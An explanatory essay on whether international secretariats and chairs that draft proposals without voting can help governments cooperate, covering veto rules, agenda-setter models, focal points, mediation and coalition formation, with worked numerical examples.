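# International bodies that draft proposals without deciding: can they help governments act together?

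## Secretariats, vetoes and the problems governments share

An international organisation is a standing body that governments set up to handle matters that cross their borders, such as trade, disease, pollution or war. Most have a secretariat, a permanent staff that works for the organisation and not for any one member. In many, the staff or the person who chairs the meetings may draft the text that the governments then negotiate over. Only the governments decide whether to accept it, and often a single refusal is enough to block it. Scholars of international cooperation have long asked whether officials who can draft but not decide can help governments act together when the governments have failed to do so by themselves.

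In European Union (EU) foreign policy, for example, the country holding the EU's presidency chaired the meetings of foreign ministers before 2009, and the chair changed every six months. The Lisbon Treaty gave the job to an official, the High Representative for Foreign Affairs and Security Policy, who normally serves for five years. According to *Allocating political attention in the EU's foreign and security policy* (Häge, 2020), the chair draws up agendas, decides how long ministers spend on each item, talks to governments one at a time and tables compromise texts. Most policy decisions still need the unanimous agreement of the member states, and a simple majority of them can overrule the chair on procedure. Supporters of the reform hoped it would make policy-making steadier and quicker. Häge measured how long working parties met on each subject between 2001 and 2014 and found that the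 new post had little immediate effect on the agenda, perhaps because its holders lacked capability and ambition rather than because their powers were weak.

In this role the High Representative is a *drafting body*, meaning a secretariat, chair or coordinator that may write a joint proposal but has no vote on it and cannot impose it. The term covers single officials as well as whole staffs. A deciding body, by contrast, can bind governments without asking them again, as an international court does when it rules on a dispute. Other bodies only host meetings. Their staff book the rooms, circulate governments' papers and keep the minutes. One institution can both draft and decide. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts laws that it cannot pass, but it also adopts binding rules to apply laws already in force (Best 2020, *The EU agenda and the right of initiative*).

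Governments can give up authority through *delegation* or *pooling*. Delegation means giving tasks such as drafting, monitoring or settling disputes to a body independent of the member governments. Pooling means giving up the national veto in favour of some form of majority voting. Governments that set up a drafting body but keep their vetoes have delegated without pooling. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling*, see no reason to expect the two to occur together, since a strong, independent secretariat can work in an organisation where every member keeps its veto, and a weak one in an organisation that votes by majority. *Measuring International Authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) scores the two separately for 76 organisations in each year from 1950 to 2010.

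### How much power a drafter has

The Commission has the strongest drafting power of any body discussed here. With few exceptions, the EU's legislators (the Council of member governments and the European Parliament) can adopt a law only if the Commission has proposed it. According to Best, the Commission can therefore revise its proposal during the talks to win over a majority, require the Council to act unanimously on amendments it strongly opposes, and, as a last resort, withdraw the proposal. When it withdrew one in 2013, the Council sued. The Court of Justice sided with the Commission in 2015 but added that the power to withdraw does not amount to a veto over legislation.

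Governments granted these powers because they wanted someone to speak for the common interest, and because the smaller countries wanted protection against the larger ones. The second motive still shows in the EU's voting rules, which set a lower threshold for Commission proposals than for texts from anyone else. When the Council acts on a Commission proposal, 55 per cent of the member states (15 of 27) must agree. When it acts without one, 72 per cent (20 of 27) must agree.

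A drafting body has less control when member governments can also make proposals. In police and judicial cooperation on criminal matters, a group of at least a quarter of the EU's member states can submit its own proposal, so a government that dislikes the Commission's draft can look for allies and write another.

A chair's text has even weaker legal standing, but it can matter a good deal in practice. *Formal leadership in multilateral negotiations* (Tallberg, 2006) describes how chairs manage the agenda, broker agreements and represent the meeting to outsiders. When dozens of delegations have each proposed wording, they may let the chair merge it all into a single negotiating text, because amending one document is much easier than comparing dozens. Any delegation can still object to the chair's version, and none has to accept it, but from then on a delegation that wants different wording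 has to argue for changes to that text.

Bodies at the informal end of the range have hardly any staff. *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (Roger, 2016) counts the G20 group of large economies and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC among hundreds of informal organisations, which typically lack a large bureaucracy and a firm basis in international law. A coordinator in such a group can draft proposals only as long as the members allow it. The network in which government institutes jointly test AI models belongs somewhere near this end.

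### Who can say no

A *veto* is the power of a single government to stop a joint decision. The voting rule determines whether governments have one. Suppose ten governments consider a draft, and eight support it while two dislike it but do not object. Under *unanimity* the draft fails because every member must vote for it, but under *consensus* it passes because nobody has objected. If one of the two objects, the draft also fails under consensus, but it would still pass by majority vote. When a veto stops a proposal, the *status quo*, which is whatever happens if the governments adopt nothing, continues.

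Weighted voting, which gives some members more votes than others, can give a few members a veto. Lockwood Payton (2010), in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, mentions a case in which major institutional changes need 85 per cent of the votes and the largest shareholder holds 17 per cent, which lets the shareholder block these changes alone.

Consensus is hard to classify because organisations define it differently. In the World Trade Organization (WTO), it exists if no member present formally objects. In the International Renewable Energy Agency, it exists even if up to two members object. At the International Monetary Fund, the chair takes "the sense of the meeting", a position whose supporters would have enough votes to win. Of these, only the WTO's version gives each member a veto in the sense used here. Some scholars doubt that this veto is equally useful to all members,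 because weak states have the right to object but strong ones can offer them inducements or threaten to walk away.

How common is each rule? The usual reference is Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, a dataset of 266 organisations. Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-making in international organizations*, give its breakdown for 2004 as 44 per cent majority voting, 18 per cent weighted voting and 35 per cent unanimity or consensus. (The founders of nine organisations had set no rule at all, which accounts for the rest.)

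A somewhat newer count, *What Consensus?* (Gould 2016), separates consensus from unanimity. This unpublished draft covers 219 organisations and finds that over 40 per cent used consensus as their main rule by 2012, while strict unanimity was the least common rule. The share using consensus is 27.2 per cent among organisations founded between 1945 and 1989, and 60 per cent among those founded between 1990 and 2012. The gap between the earlier count's 35 per cent and Gould's 40 per cent does not measure change over time, because the samples and coding differ. The contrast between older and younger organisations within Gould's data is more informative, though a draft deserves some caution.

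Neither count shows how often a drafter faces a veto. Although the UN Charter provides for majority votes in the General Assembly, Lockwood Payton reported in 2010 that roughly three-quarters of its resolutions passed without a vote. A government that holds out there can delay a text, but all the members know that it can be outvoted. Lockwood Payton found 18 organisations whose rules call for seeking consensus but also allow a formal vote, nearly always as a fallback. Another 68 require unanimity or strict consensus with no fallback, and the veto is strongest there.

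### Four problems and an obstacle

A draft can help only if it fits the reason governments are failing to act. Four such reasons are easy to confuse, so each has its own small table. In each table, two countries choose at the same time. The first number in a cell is country A's gain and the second is country B's, both measured against doing nothing or failing to match. The numbers are invented, and only their order affects the type of problem. An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices from which neither country gains by changing its own choice alone.

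*Free-riding* means enjoying a shared benefit without helping to provide it. Suppose that either of two countries can cut a pollutant at a cost of 3 to itself, and that each cut is worth 2 to each country.

| | B cuts | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A does not** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A is better off by 1 if it does not cut, whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both end up with 0, although each would have had 1 if both had cut. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. A draft can help by adding inspections, penalties or rewards that change these payoffs, which better wording alone cannot do.

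In a *coordination problem*, everyone gains by doing the same thing but must settle on which thing to do. The problem is mildest when everyone prefers the same option, such as a technical standard X that works better than its rival Y.

| | B adopts X | B adopts Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts X** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A adopts Y** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

There are two equilibria, and the countries can get stuck in the worse one if each expects the other to stay with Y. A draft that names X may be enough to move them to the better one. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) attributes the conventions that govern shipping, telecommunications and commercial aviation to shared interests of roughly this kind.

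Things get harder when A already uses X and B already uses Y, and each would prefer the other to do the switching.

| | B adopts X | B adopts Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts X** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A adopts Y** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Two governments may prefer different standards but still both want to match. Any draft that picks one standard favours the government that prefers it, so the drafter has to persuade the other that holding out is hopeless, or propose compensation.

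In an *assurance problem*, each party would cooperate if it were sure the others would too. Arce and Sandler illustrate this with the economist Jack Hirshleifer's example of a dike around a circular island, where the lowest stretch determines how safe everyone is. Suppose a finished dike is worth 4 to each of two countries, each half costs 3 to build, and half a dike is worth nothing.

| | B builds | B does not |
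|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| **A does not** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

No government here wants to free-ride. If B builds, A wants to build too, but A hesitates because it might end up building alone. If A puts the chance that B will build at *p*, building yields 4*p* − 3 on average, which beats doing nothing only when *p* is above three-quarters. A draft could lower the risk with a clause that delays all duties until enough governments have joined.

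Real problems do not always fit neatly into one type, and the same shared good can change type when its costs and returns change. In one of Arce and Sandler's examples, the first unit of a shared good is worth 3 to each country, the second adds only 1, and a unit costs 2. Each country would gain by contributing alone, but would prefer that the other did it, a situation game theorists call Chicken. If both choose at random, using the odds in the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each contributes half the time, and a quarter of the time neither does. A draft that specifies which country should contribute would prevent that waste, though the country named may well question why it was chosen.

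All of this assumes that governments know each other's numbers, but they often don't, and they have reason to hide their own. Suppose a monitoring station costs 10 and two governments would each pay up to 6, but each claims its limit is 4. The offers add up to 8, so the talks fail, although both would have accepted an even split. A drafter who learns the real limits in private can propose a text that both will accept. Häge describes how chairs do this in bilateral talks known as "confessionals", and argues that governments are likely to be more truthful with a neutral official than with a chair who has national interests.

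A government can still understate its limit to an official if it expects the draft to fall midway between the limits that governments report. Officials may also have leanings of their own. *Limits of Expertise* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, 2026) models a secretariat that "shades" its recommendations, and does so less the more expert it is.

### Adoption, compliance and effect

A drafting body can succeed in one sense and fail in another. *Adoption* means that governments agree a text, *compliance* that they do what it says, and *effect* that the problem shrinks as a result. Researchers most often count adoption, because organisations publish their decisions. The dataset described in *Introducing the Intergovernmental Policy Output Dataset (IPOD)* holds close to 37,000 policy acts by 13 organisations from 1980 to 2015, and Sommerer and colleagues measure performance by the yearly growth in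 such output. They acknowledge that a decision is only a first step towards solving a problem.

A government that could have vetoed a text but let it pass can be expected to comply if the problem is one of coordination, because nobody gains by departing from an agreed standard. When governments can free-ride, however, one may have reason to vote for a treaty and then break it. In the first table, A gains 1 if both countries cut, so it has good reason to vote for a treaty that requires both to cut. Once B complies, A gains another 1 by ignoring the treaty.

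The gap between compliance and effect is harder to see, because a treaty that governments comply with looks like a success. The Helsinki Protocol of 8 July 1985 committed European governments to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent from their 1980 levels. Arce and Sandler report that most signatories had already met that target or were well on the way to it when they adopted the text, and that on average they had made two-thirds of the cut before the treaty was drafted. The United Kingdom, whose pollution followed a very different pattern, did not sign. A later comparison of signatories with non-signatories would have shown a clear difference in emissions, but much of that difference would have existed without the protocol.

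## What a drafter can get past a veto in theory

Governments have to adopt a text before they can comply with it, and the standard model of adoption comes from the study of local budget referendums. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official who proposes a budget that voters can accept or reject but not amend. If they reject it, spending goes to a level that the rules have already fixed. An official who wants to spend a lot therefore proposes the largest budget that a majority still prefers to this fallback. The model carries over to an international organisation if a secretariat replaces the official, governments replace the voters, and unanimity replaces majority rule.

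### A line of policies

In a simple model, possible policies are points on a line, where a higher number means a stricter rule, such as a deeper cut in a pollutant. Each government prefers one point and likes a text less the further it lies from that point in either direction. The status quo is 0. Three governments prefer 2, 4 and 9 respectively. The drafter wants 10 and may propose one text.

The government that prefers 2 is two steps from its preferred point under the status quo. It would be just as far away at 4, so it accepts only texts from 0 to 4. In general, a government that prefers *p* and faces a lower status quo *s* accepts texts from *s* to 2*p* − *s*, assuming it votes yes when indifferent.

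| Government prefers | Furthest text it accepts if the status quo is 0 | Furthest text it accepts if the status quo is −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 11 |
| 9 | 18 | 21 |

Under unanimity, the drafter can go no further than the lowest limit among the governments, which is 4 when the status quo is 0. If two votes out of three are enough, the drafter can ignore the government that prefers 2 and propose 8, which the other two accept.

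All three governments gain from a move from 0 to 2, but their interests conflict beyond 2. Under unanimity, the drafter's influence is therefore limited to choosing a point between 2 and 4. If it chooses 4, the least willing government is exactly as well off as before, whereas all three would gain at 2 or 3. Once 4 is the status quo, the government that prefers 2 will veto any increase, and the other two will veto any decrease.

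Now suppose the status quo worsens to −3, perhaps because an earlier agreement expires. The lowest limit rises to 7, so the drafter can get 7 through under unanimity. The government that prefers 2 still prefers 2, but it accepts 7 because 7 is no further from 2 than −3 is. It ends up worse off than it was when the status quo was 0. If two votes out of three were enough, the limit would be 11, and the drafter would get its preferred point, 10.

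School districts in Oregon provide some evidence that the fallback matters this much. Before 1987, the fallback when voters rejected a district's budget was often zero or very little. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, find that this sharply limited the districts' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. No single voter in Oregon had a veto, so the finding supports the part of the model about the status quo, not the part about unanimity.

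If a fourth government joins and prefers the status quo of 0, any change makes it worse off, so no proposal can pass under unanimity, however skilful the drafter. A proposal of 4 would still pass under a rule requiring three votes out of four.

The model makes strong assumptions about the drafter. Rosenthal (2012) writes in *The Setter Model* that it "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". For example, it assumes that the drafter knows every government's limit and so never proposes a text that someone will block. Real drafts do fail, perhaps partly because drafters don't know these limits. Suppose the drafter thinks the least willing government is equally likely to prefer 0.5 or 2, so that its limit is either 1 or 4. A text at 1 will certainly pass. A text at 4 passes half the time, which yields 2 on average, so a drafter that cares only about the average will propose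 4. Half the time the governments then stay at 0, although all of them would have accepted 1.

### Payments and packages

A drafter can also try to compensate a government that holds a veto. Take the four governments again, with the status quo at 0, and suppose that one step on the line is worth one unit of money to each of them. A text at 4 leaves the government that prefers 0 worse off by 4 units and the one that prefers 2 as well off as before. The other two gain 4 units each. If the text commits these two to jointly pay the first government slightly more than 4 units, no government has a reason to veto it.

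With payments, the furthest text that all four governments would accept is 6. At 6, the governments that prefer 0 and 2 lose 6 and 2, and the governments that prefer 4 and 9 gain 2 and 6, so the gains just cover the losses. Without payments, the four could not agree on any text. For the original three governments, the limit with payments is 10, which is the drafter's own first choice. At 10, the government that prefers 9 gains 8 and the other two lose 6 and 2, so the gains again just cover the losses.

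These sums assume that governments report their losses honestly. The government that prefers 0 loses four units from a text at 4, but it could hold out for nearly all of the eight units that the two paying governments would gain. The drafter can write a payment into the text, but it has no money of its own and cannot make anyone pay.

Combining two proposals can also get past a veto, without any payment. Suppose a rule at 2 leaves the reluctant government worse off by 2 and each of the other three better off by 2. A separate text opens the others' markets to the reluctant government's exports, which leaves it better off by 3 and each of them worse off by 1. The reluctant government would veto the first text alone, and the others would veto the second. Together, the two texts leave every government better off by 1. A secretariat that handles both subjects is well placed to spot such a trade.

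Under unanimity a package has to leave every government at least as well off as the status quo, but under majority voting it can leave some worse off. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a drafter that can make a series of proposals before a deadline, adjusting each one to the result of the previous vote. If the proposals can include transfers, the drafter gets its favourite outcome under any voting rule that gives no single voter a veto, because in each round it can find a text that takes something from one voter and gives the drafter and the remaining voters a little more.

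Ali and colleagues also calculate how long this takes. With *n* voters, of whom *q* must agree, *n*/(*n* − *q*) rounds, rounded up, are enough. For eleven governments, that means three rounds if six votes carry a proposal and eleven rounds if ten votes do. If all eleven must agree, the formula divides by zero and the result no longer holds. So going from ten required votes to unanimity makes more difference to the drafter than one extra vote would suggest.

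Extra rounds do not help the drafter if policies lie on a single line and it has no transfers to offer. With two votes out of three, the drafter can move the policy to 8, but the governments that prefer 2 and 4 will then both refuse to go further.

### The right to amend

The analysis so far assumes that governments can only accept or reject the draft. In most negotiations they can also change it, which can remove much of the drafter's advantage. Suppose that two votes out of three are enough to adopt or amend a text, and that the drafter proposes 8. The governments that prefer 2 and 4 amend the text to 4. No later amendment can pass, because two of the three governments would vote against any move up or down from 4.

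Now suppose that two governments can still adopt a text, but all three must agree to amend it. The government that prefers 9 blocks any reduction, so the choice is again between 8 and the status quo, and 8 passes. The political scientist George Tsebelis concludes more generally that a drafter is powerful when others find its proposal easier to accept than to change. The Commission has this advantage under majority voting because it can insist on unanimity for amendments.

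When accepting and amending a draft both require unanimity, the drafter loses this advantage. The government that prefers 2 can refuse a draft at 4 and offer 2 instead, which the others still prefer to 0. The outcome then depends on which government can hold out longer, and writing the first draft helps much less.

Tsebelis and Garrett argue in *The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union* that national vetoes made the Commission's agenda-setting power "negligible" from 1958 to 1987. In their account, the Single European Act of 1987 moved the Council towards weighted majority voting, and the Commission became the main force behind integration, as long as its proposals suited the governments whose votes it needed for a majority.

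They add that vetoes can strengthen officials in another role, applying or interpreting existing laws, because governments that find it hard to pass new laws also find it hard to overrule these officials. The Court of Justice benefited from this before 1987. The Commission benefited less, because the Council passed few laws for it to carry out.

Other scholars credit the Commission with informal influence based on its expertise, contacts and reputation for impartiality. Tsebelis and Garrett answer that an institution with strong formal powers does not need such influence, while one with weak powers may have nothing else. Most drafting bodies whose members keep their vetoes have weak formal powers. The models in this section leave out expertise and reputation, so they may underestimate what such a body can do.

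### One model under two voting rules

Historical evidence cannot show what the Commission would have achieved in the same years under a different rule, but a model can. *Uncovered Power* (Console Battilana 2007), a working paper from the CESifo research network, models three countries that each have a tariff that benefits their own producers and harms the other two countries. A drafter modelled on the Commission wants to abolish all three tariffs. It can make several proposals in a row, and only the policy that stands after the last vote takes effect.

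In an invented example, three countries each gain 5 from their own tariff and lose 2 from each of the other two. Each country gets 5 − 4 = 1 with all three tariffs and 0 with none, so all three prefer to keep the tariffs. The drafter dislikes country 1's tariff most and country 3's least. There are three rounds of majority voting.

In the last round the drafter can always remove one tariff, because the two countries that did not impose it gain from its removal. The countries know this from the start. If they reject the first proposal, the drafter can use the remaining two rounds to remove the tariffs of countries 1 and 2, leaving only country 3's and giving countries 1 and 2 a payoff of −2 each. So when the drafter proposes in the first round to abolish all three tariffs, countries 1 and 2 vote yes, since 0 is better than −2. The drafter gets its first choice, although every country preferred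 the status quo.

Under unanimity all the tariffs stay. Each possible cut would hurt at least one country, and that country vetoes it.

This result is harsher than in the example with preferred points of 2, 4 and 9, where unanimity still allowed a move to 4, but it depends on how much the tariffs are worth. If each tariff were worth 3 to its own country instead of 5, each country would get 3 − 4 = −1 with all three in place. Each would still veto the removal of its own tariff alone, but all would accept a package that abolished the three together. Under unanimity, a drafter loses the power to play countries off against each other but can still get a text through when every country gains from it.

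Console Battilana uses the model to explain why EU trade policy became more liberal in the 1990s while some sectors kept high protection. Average tariffs on manufactures fell by 38 per cent, but the 49 highest EU tariffs in 1997 were all on farm products. A government could claim that farming touched its "vital interests" and insist on unanimity. This pattern gives the model some support, but the paper does not model when governments would make that claim. It also shows that lobbies active in several countries at once could protect a tariff even under majority voting, so lobbying could also explain the farm tariffs.

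### Standing aside

Under consensus, a government can also let a text pass by saying nothing. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) models three responses to a proposal: support, standing aside and veto.

A member loses something by taking a public position for or against a text, and loses more by vetoing it. A member that vetoes also gives up whatever it gains from the meeting reaching a decision at all, and it may lose future cooperation. In one of the paper's illustrations, a member loses 0.5 by taking a public position and a further 0.25 by vetoing, and it gains 0.5 if the meeting reaches a decision. It therefore speaks in favour only if it values the text at more than 0.5, and it gains from a veto only if it dislikes the text by more than 1.25, the sum of the three amounts.

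Every member in between stays silent, whether it mildly likes the text or quite dislikes it, and the meeting record shows only that the text passed. A member that dislikes the text by 2 would gain 0.75 by blocking it, so it stays silent only if it expects blocking to lose it at least that much in future cooperation.

The proposer can also choose how demanding the text is, which van Elteren and Kleshnina call its "bite" and measure from 0 to 1. Each member has a limit on the bite it will let pass. This limit is the sum of what the member gains from a decision, what it would lose now by vetoing and what it would lose later, divided by the harm each unit of bite does to it. The lowest limit, not the number of opponents, determines how demanding a text can pass. If the limits are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, the ceiling is 0.3. Adding ten opponents with limits of 0.5 would not change the ceiling, but adding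 one with a limit of 0.1 would lower it to 0.1.

The lowest limit also decided the outcome in the simpler model, with three governments on a line. Here, though, a veto also hurts the government that uses it, so members let through some texts that they like less than the status quo. Suppose a veto leaves each government on the line worse off by the equivalent of one step. The government that prefers 2 then tolerates proposals up to 5 instead of 4. The government that prefers 0 lets 1 pass, whereas in the simpler model it blocked every change.

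### When softening a text is too easy

The prospect of future cooperation can raise these limits further, but only if members believe a veto would damage it. Van Elteren and Kleshnina show how this belief can fail in a game with two members who take turns to propose. When a text with bite *x* passes, the proposer gains *x* and the other member loses *x*. Suppose a veto brings a loss of 0.5 and each member values the next round at 80 per cent of the present one.

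If the future didn't matter, the responding member would accept a bite of up to 0.5, the amount it would lose by vetoing. But if both members expect any veto, or any departure from the usual proposal, to end real cooperation and leave them passing only empty texts from then on, a bite of up to 0.9 can pass. A member that accepts 0.9 today will gain 0.9 when its own turn comes, lose 0.9 the round after, and so on. Its total discounted loss is 0.9/1.8 = 0.5, the same as from a veto.

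After a veto, the next proposer is supposed to offer an empty text, which gives it nothing. If it is free to write what it likes, it can instead offer a text with a bite of 0.5. The other member lets this pass, because a veto would also leave it 0.5 worse off and would not change what happens later. The proposer does better with this compromise, so it will not carry out the punishment. Both members can foresee this, so the threat no longer deters them from vetoing the demanding text. They can still agree, but on a text with a bite of 0.5 instead of 0.9.

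Restricting proposals can preserve the threat. If the proposer may submit only the demanding text or the empty one, it has no compromise to offer after a veto. A minimum level for any text with real content, or a charge for departing from the usual proposal, can have the same effect.

The members in this game write their own proposals, so applying the result to a secretariat is an extrapolation. Chairs often win praise for breaking a deadlock with softer wording. If governments come to expect this, they have less to fear from blocking the stronger text. Van Elteren and Kleshnina examine only one pattern of threats, however, and governments may have other ways to sustain a demanding agreement.

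They also had pairs of simple learning programs play a related game for two million rounds. In a setting where the relationship almost always continued, the programs reached agreement in 95 per cent of the final rounds. Yet only 0.3 per cent of the pairs had learned rules that neither program could gain by breaking in any situation, including disputes that hardly ever arose. When the programs started with more optimistic expectations, agreement fell to 77 per cent and the share of pairs with stable rules rose to between 38 and 39 per cent. Frequent agreement was therefore a poor guide to stability in both cases, though the gap depended heavily on the starting expectations. The settings do not come from any real institution, although the paper also examines records of the Antarctic Treaty meetings.

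### Why governments may keep the veto anyway

In nearly all these models, a drafter can go further under majority voting than under unanimity. One explanation for why so many governments still hold on to unanimity is that it protects them from decisions they dislike. The economists Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli gave another in 2006. As van Elteren and Kleshnina summarise it, an organisation without outside enforcement needs a voting rule that its members will respect voluntarily, and unanimity may be the only such rule.

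If two of the three governments on the line are enough to adopt a proposal, 8 passes, and the government that prefers 2 ends up six steps from its preferred point instead of two. If nobody can force it to comply, it will do so only if continued cooperation is worth more to it than the four steps it has lost. Otherwise it ignores the decision, and the drafter gains nothing in practice from majority voting. A text at 4, adopted unanimously, leaves no government worse off than under the status quo.

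The case for unanimity is weaker where members value the organisation highly and expect to win some votes and lose others, because a government that loses a vote still has a reason to comply. Unanimity also doesn't stop a government from free-riding on a text it voted for.

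## When a shared proposal changes what governments do

In the models of voting, governments compare a draft with the status quo. But governments deal with shared problems mostly outside the meeting, where each one's best choice often depends on what it expects the others to do. A draft can change those expectations even if nobody has to follow it. Under some rules, it can also change what a government gains by holding back.

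### Expecting the same thing

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not arrange it beforehand. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called this kind of choice a *focal point*, an option that everyone expects everyone else to choose.

A draft can become a focal point for governments with a coordination problem. In the first section's example of rival standards, each country gains 2 if both use its own standard, 1 if both use the other's and 0 otherwise. Suppose a secretariat publishes a draft proposing X, the standard A already uses. If B thinks A will follow the draft with probability *p*, adopting X yields B *p* on average and adopting Y yields 2(1 − *p*). B therefore follows the draft if *p* is above two-thirds, although it would rather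 both used Y. A, which prefers X, follows if it thinks the probability that B will follow is above one-third.

A rival draft that names Y can destroy this confidence, because each government then has to guess which text the others will follow. Unequal gains can also destroy it. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) warned in the subtitle of *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* that even tiny differences in payoff may cause large coordination failures.

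The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast applied Schelling's idea to the EU's internal market in the early 1990s. Governments that wanted freer trade could choose among many sets of rules, each dividing the gains differently. In 1979 the Court of Justice had ruled, in a case about the French liqueur Cassis de Dijon, that goods lawfully sold in one member state should in principle be admitted to the others. Garrett and Weingast argued that this principle gave the governments a common solution to build on. But the Court's ruling had legal force, so a mere proposal would probably have had less effect.

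Leeson, Coyne and Boettke expect more of focal points. They start from a world of extreme conflict, with nobody to define or enforce rules, and consider how focal points can align people's interests. But a focal point would not be enough to get countries to cut pollution in a single round of the first section's pollution game, because each country does better by not cutting, whatever the other does.

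### Advice that each country hears alone

A neutral body can sometimes do better by telling each country only its own part of a plan than by publishing the whole plan. Arce and Sandler show this with an example in which two countries can each give 0, 1 or 2 units to a shared good. The table shows each country's gain after paying for what it gives.

| | B gives 0 | B gives 1 | B gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
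| **A gives 0** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 3.5, −0.5 |
| **A gives 1** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 4.5, 2.5 |
| **A gives 2** | −0.5, 3.5 | 2.5, 4.5 | 4, 4 |

Both countries would like to reach the bottom right-hand corner, where each gets 4. But if B gives 2, A does better by giving 1, and B then does better by giving nothing. If each country makes a definite choice, the only equilibria have one country giving one unit and getting 1, while the other gives nothing and gets 3.

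Now suppose a mediator picks one of three equally likely plans at random: both countries give 2, A gives 2 and B gives 1, or A gives 1 and B gives 2. It tells each country only how much to give. A country told to give 1 knows that the other has been told to give 2, so giving 1 is its best choice. A country told to give 2 knows only that the other is equally likely to give 1 or 2. It expects 3.25 whether it gives 2, 1 or 0, so it has no reason to disobey. Each country gets 3.67 on average, more than even the free-rider gets without the mediator.

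The plan works only because the advice is private. A country told to give 2 would give nothing if it learned that the other was giving 1. Every government reads a draft treaty, so a treaty cannot give private advice, but it can do something similar by assigning roles according to a future event. Arce and Sandler mention peacekeeping, where a crisis in the Pacific draws more troops from countries such as Australia and a crisis in Europe draws more from NATO members. Governments agree on such a rule before they know where the next crisis will be.

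### When governments believe an official

A secretariat that talks to both sides may know things that each would like to know about the other. But it may also want them to act in a certain way, and they will take that into account when judging what it tells them.

Suppose A and B are dividing 10 units, and A can demand either 5 or 8. B will always accept a demand of 5. If B is firm, it always rejects 8, but if it is flexible, it accepts 8 nine times out of ten. If the talks fail, both get nothing. A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that B is flexible. Demanding 8 therefore gives A an average of 0.8 × 0.9 × 8 = 5.76, which is more than the certain 5, so A demands 8 and the talks fail 28 per cent of the time.

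An official who knows whether B is firm could prevent most of these failures, but only if A believes the official. An official who cares only about reaching an agreement will always say that B is firm, because A would then demand 5, and a demand of 5 never fails. A realises this, ignores the official and demands 8.

An official who wants A to do well has no such reason to mislead it. When B is flexible, a demand of 8 brings A 7.2 on average, and the official will say so. When B is firm, only a demand of 5 brings A anything. A can believe this official, so the talks now fail only 8 per cent of the time. A firm B also benefits, since it gets 5 instead of nothing.

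*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) develops this argument in a formal model of mediation. Harvard Gazette's *Which side are you on?* (2002) quotes an earlier version, in which Kydd points out that a mediator who only wants to make war less likely has "a strong incentive" to give such warnings even when they are untrue. The bias needed to restore trust can be small. In the example with 10 units, an official who valued any agreement at 20 plus A's share would still tell A the truth.

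This is awkward for a secretariat that serves many governments, because it cannot favour all of them. An official known to favour A can warn A that B is firm, but B has little reason to believe the same official's warnings about A. Häge argues that governments speak more freely to neutral officials, while Kydd's argument concerns whether governments will believe what officials pass on. A neutral secretariat could therefore be good at collecting information but bad at getting anyone to act on it. Putting the information into a draft doesn't solve this, since A will wonder whether the official would have proposed 5 anyway.

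The official in the example speaks only once. An official who expects to advise the same governments for years has a reputation to lose, and governments can check some claims themselves, such as pollution measurements. Kydd's objection applies most strongly to claims that nobody can check, especially claims about how far another government is prepared to go.

Governments may also mislead the mediator. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) studies parties that each want to do more when the others do more, and that each have private information about their own preferences. If the parties most inclined to act gain less than others do from the rest acting, no mediator can obtain information that changes the outcome. If they gain more, a mediator can help, provided that the relevant extreme preference is far enough from the average. Among firms that set prices, for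 example, a mediator is useless when the private information is about costs but may help when it is about demand. When communication works, it leaves no party worse off on average, whatever that party's preferences, but the total gain is smaller than the parties could achieve if they had to tell the truth.

A coordinator can also use members' private information to suggest who should act. In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) look for the best arrangement that gives members reason both to report honestly and to follow the coordinator's suggestions. In their model, a group succeeds only if a certain fraction of its members take part, at a cost to each. In the working paper, Battaglini and Palfrey (2023) report that as groups grow without limit, the chance of success approaches the same value with or without a coordinator. But where that value is zero, the chance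 falls much more slowly with a coordinator, so even a very large group can have a fair chance of success.

### Four countries and one shared benefit

Better information does not stop a government from free-riding if it already knows that it gains by doing so. A proposal can still help if it takes effect only if every government consents, because a government that refuses then loses the benefit of the others' efforts.

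In a model from Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm's *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, each of four identical countries chooses an effort *q*, which costs it *q*². Every unit of effort, whichever country makes it, is worth 2 to each country.

At effort *q*, a little more effort costs a country 2*q* per unit. A country acting alone gains 2 per unit, so it stops at an effort of 1. Total effort is then 4, and each country gains 8 at a cost of 1, for a net gain of 7. A unit is worth 8 to all four countries together, so the best joint plan is for each to raise its effort until 2*q* = 8, at an effort of 4. Total effort is then 16, and each country gains 32 at a cost of 16, for a net gain of 16.

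By the same reasoning, if only some countries cooperate, each member's effort equals the number of members. The countries outside the agreement still choose an effort of 1.

| Countries in the agreement | Effort of each member | Total effort | Net gain of a member | Net gain of an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4 | – | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | – |

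If one country leaves the full agreement and the other three go ahead with an effort of 3 each, the country that left nets 19 instead of 16, while the other three net 11 each. So an agreement that all four prefer to no agreement can still collapse.

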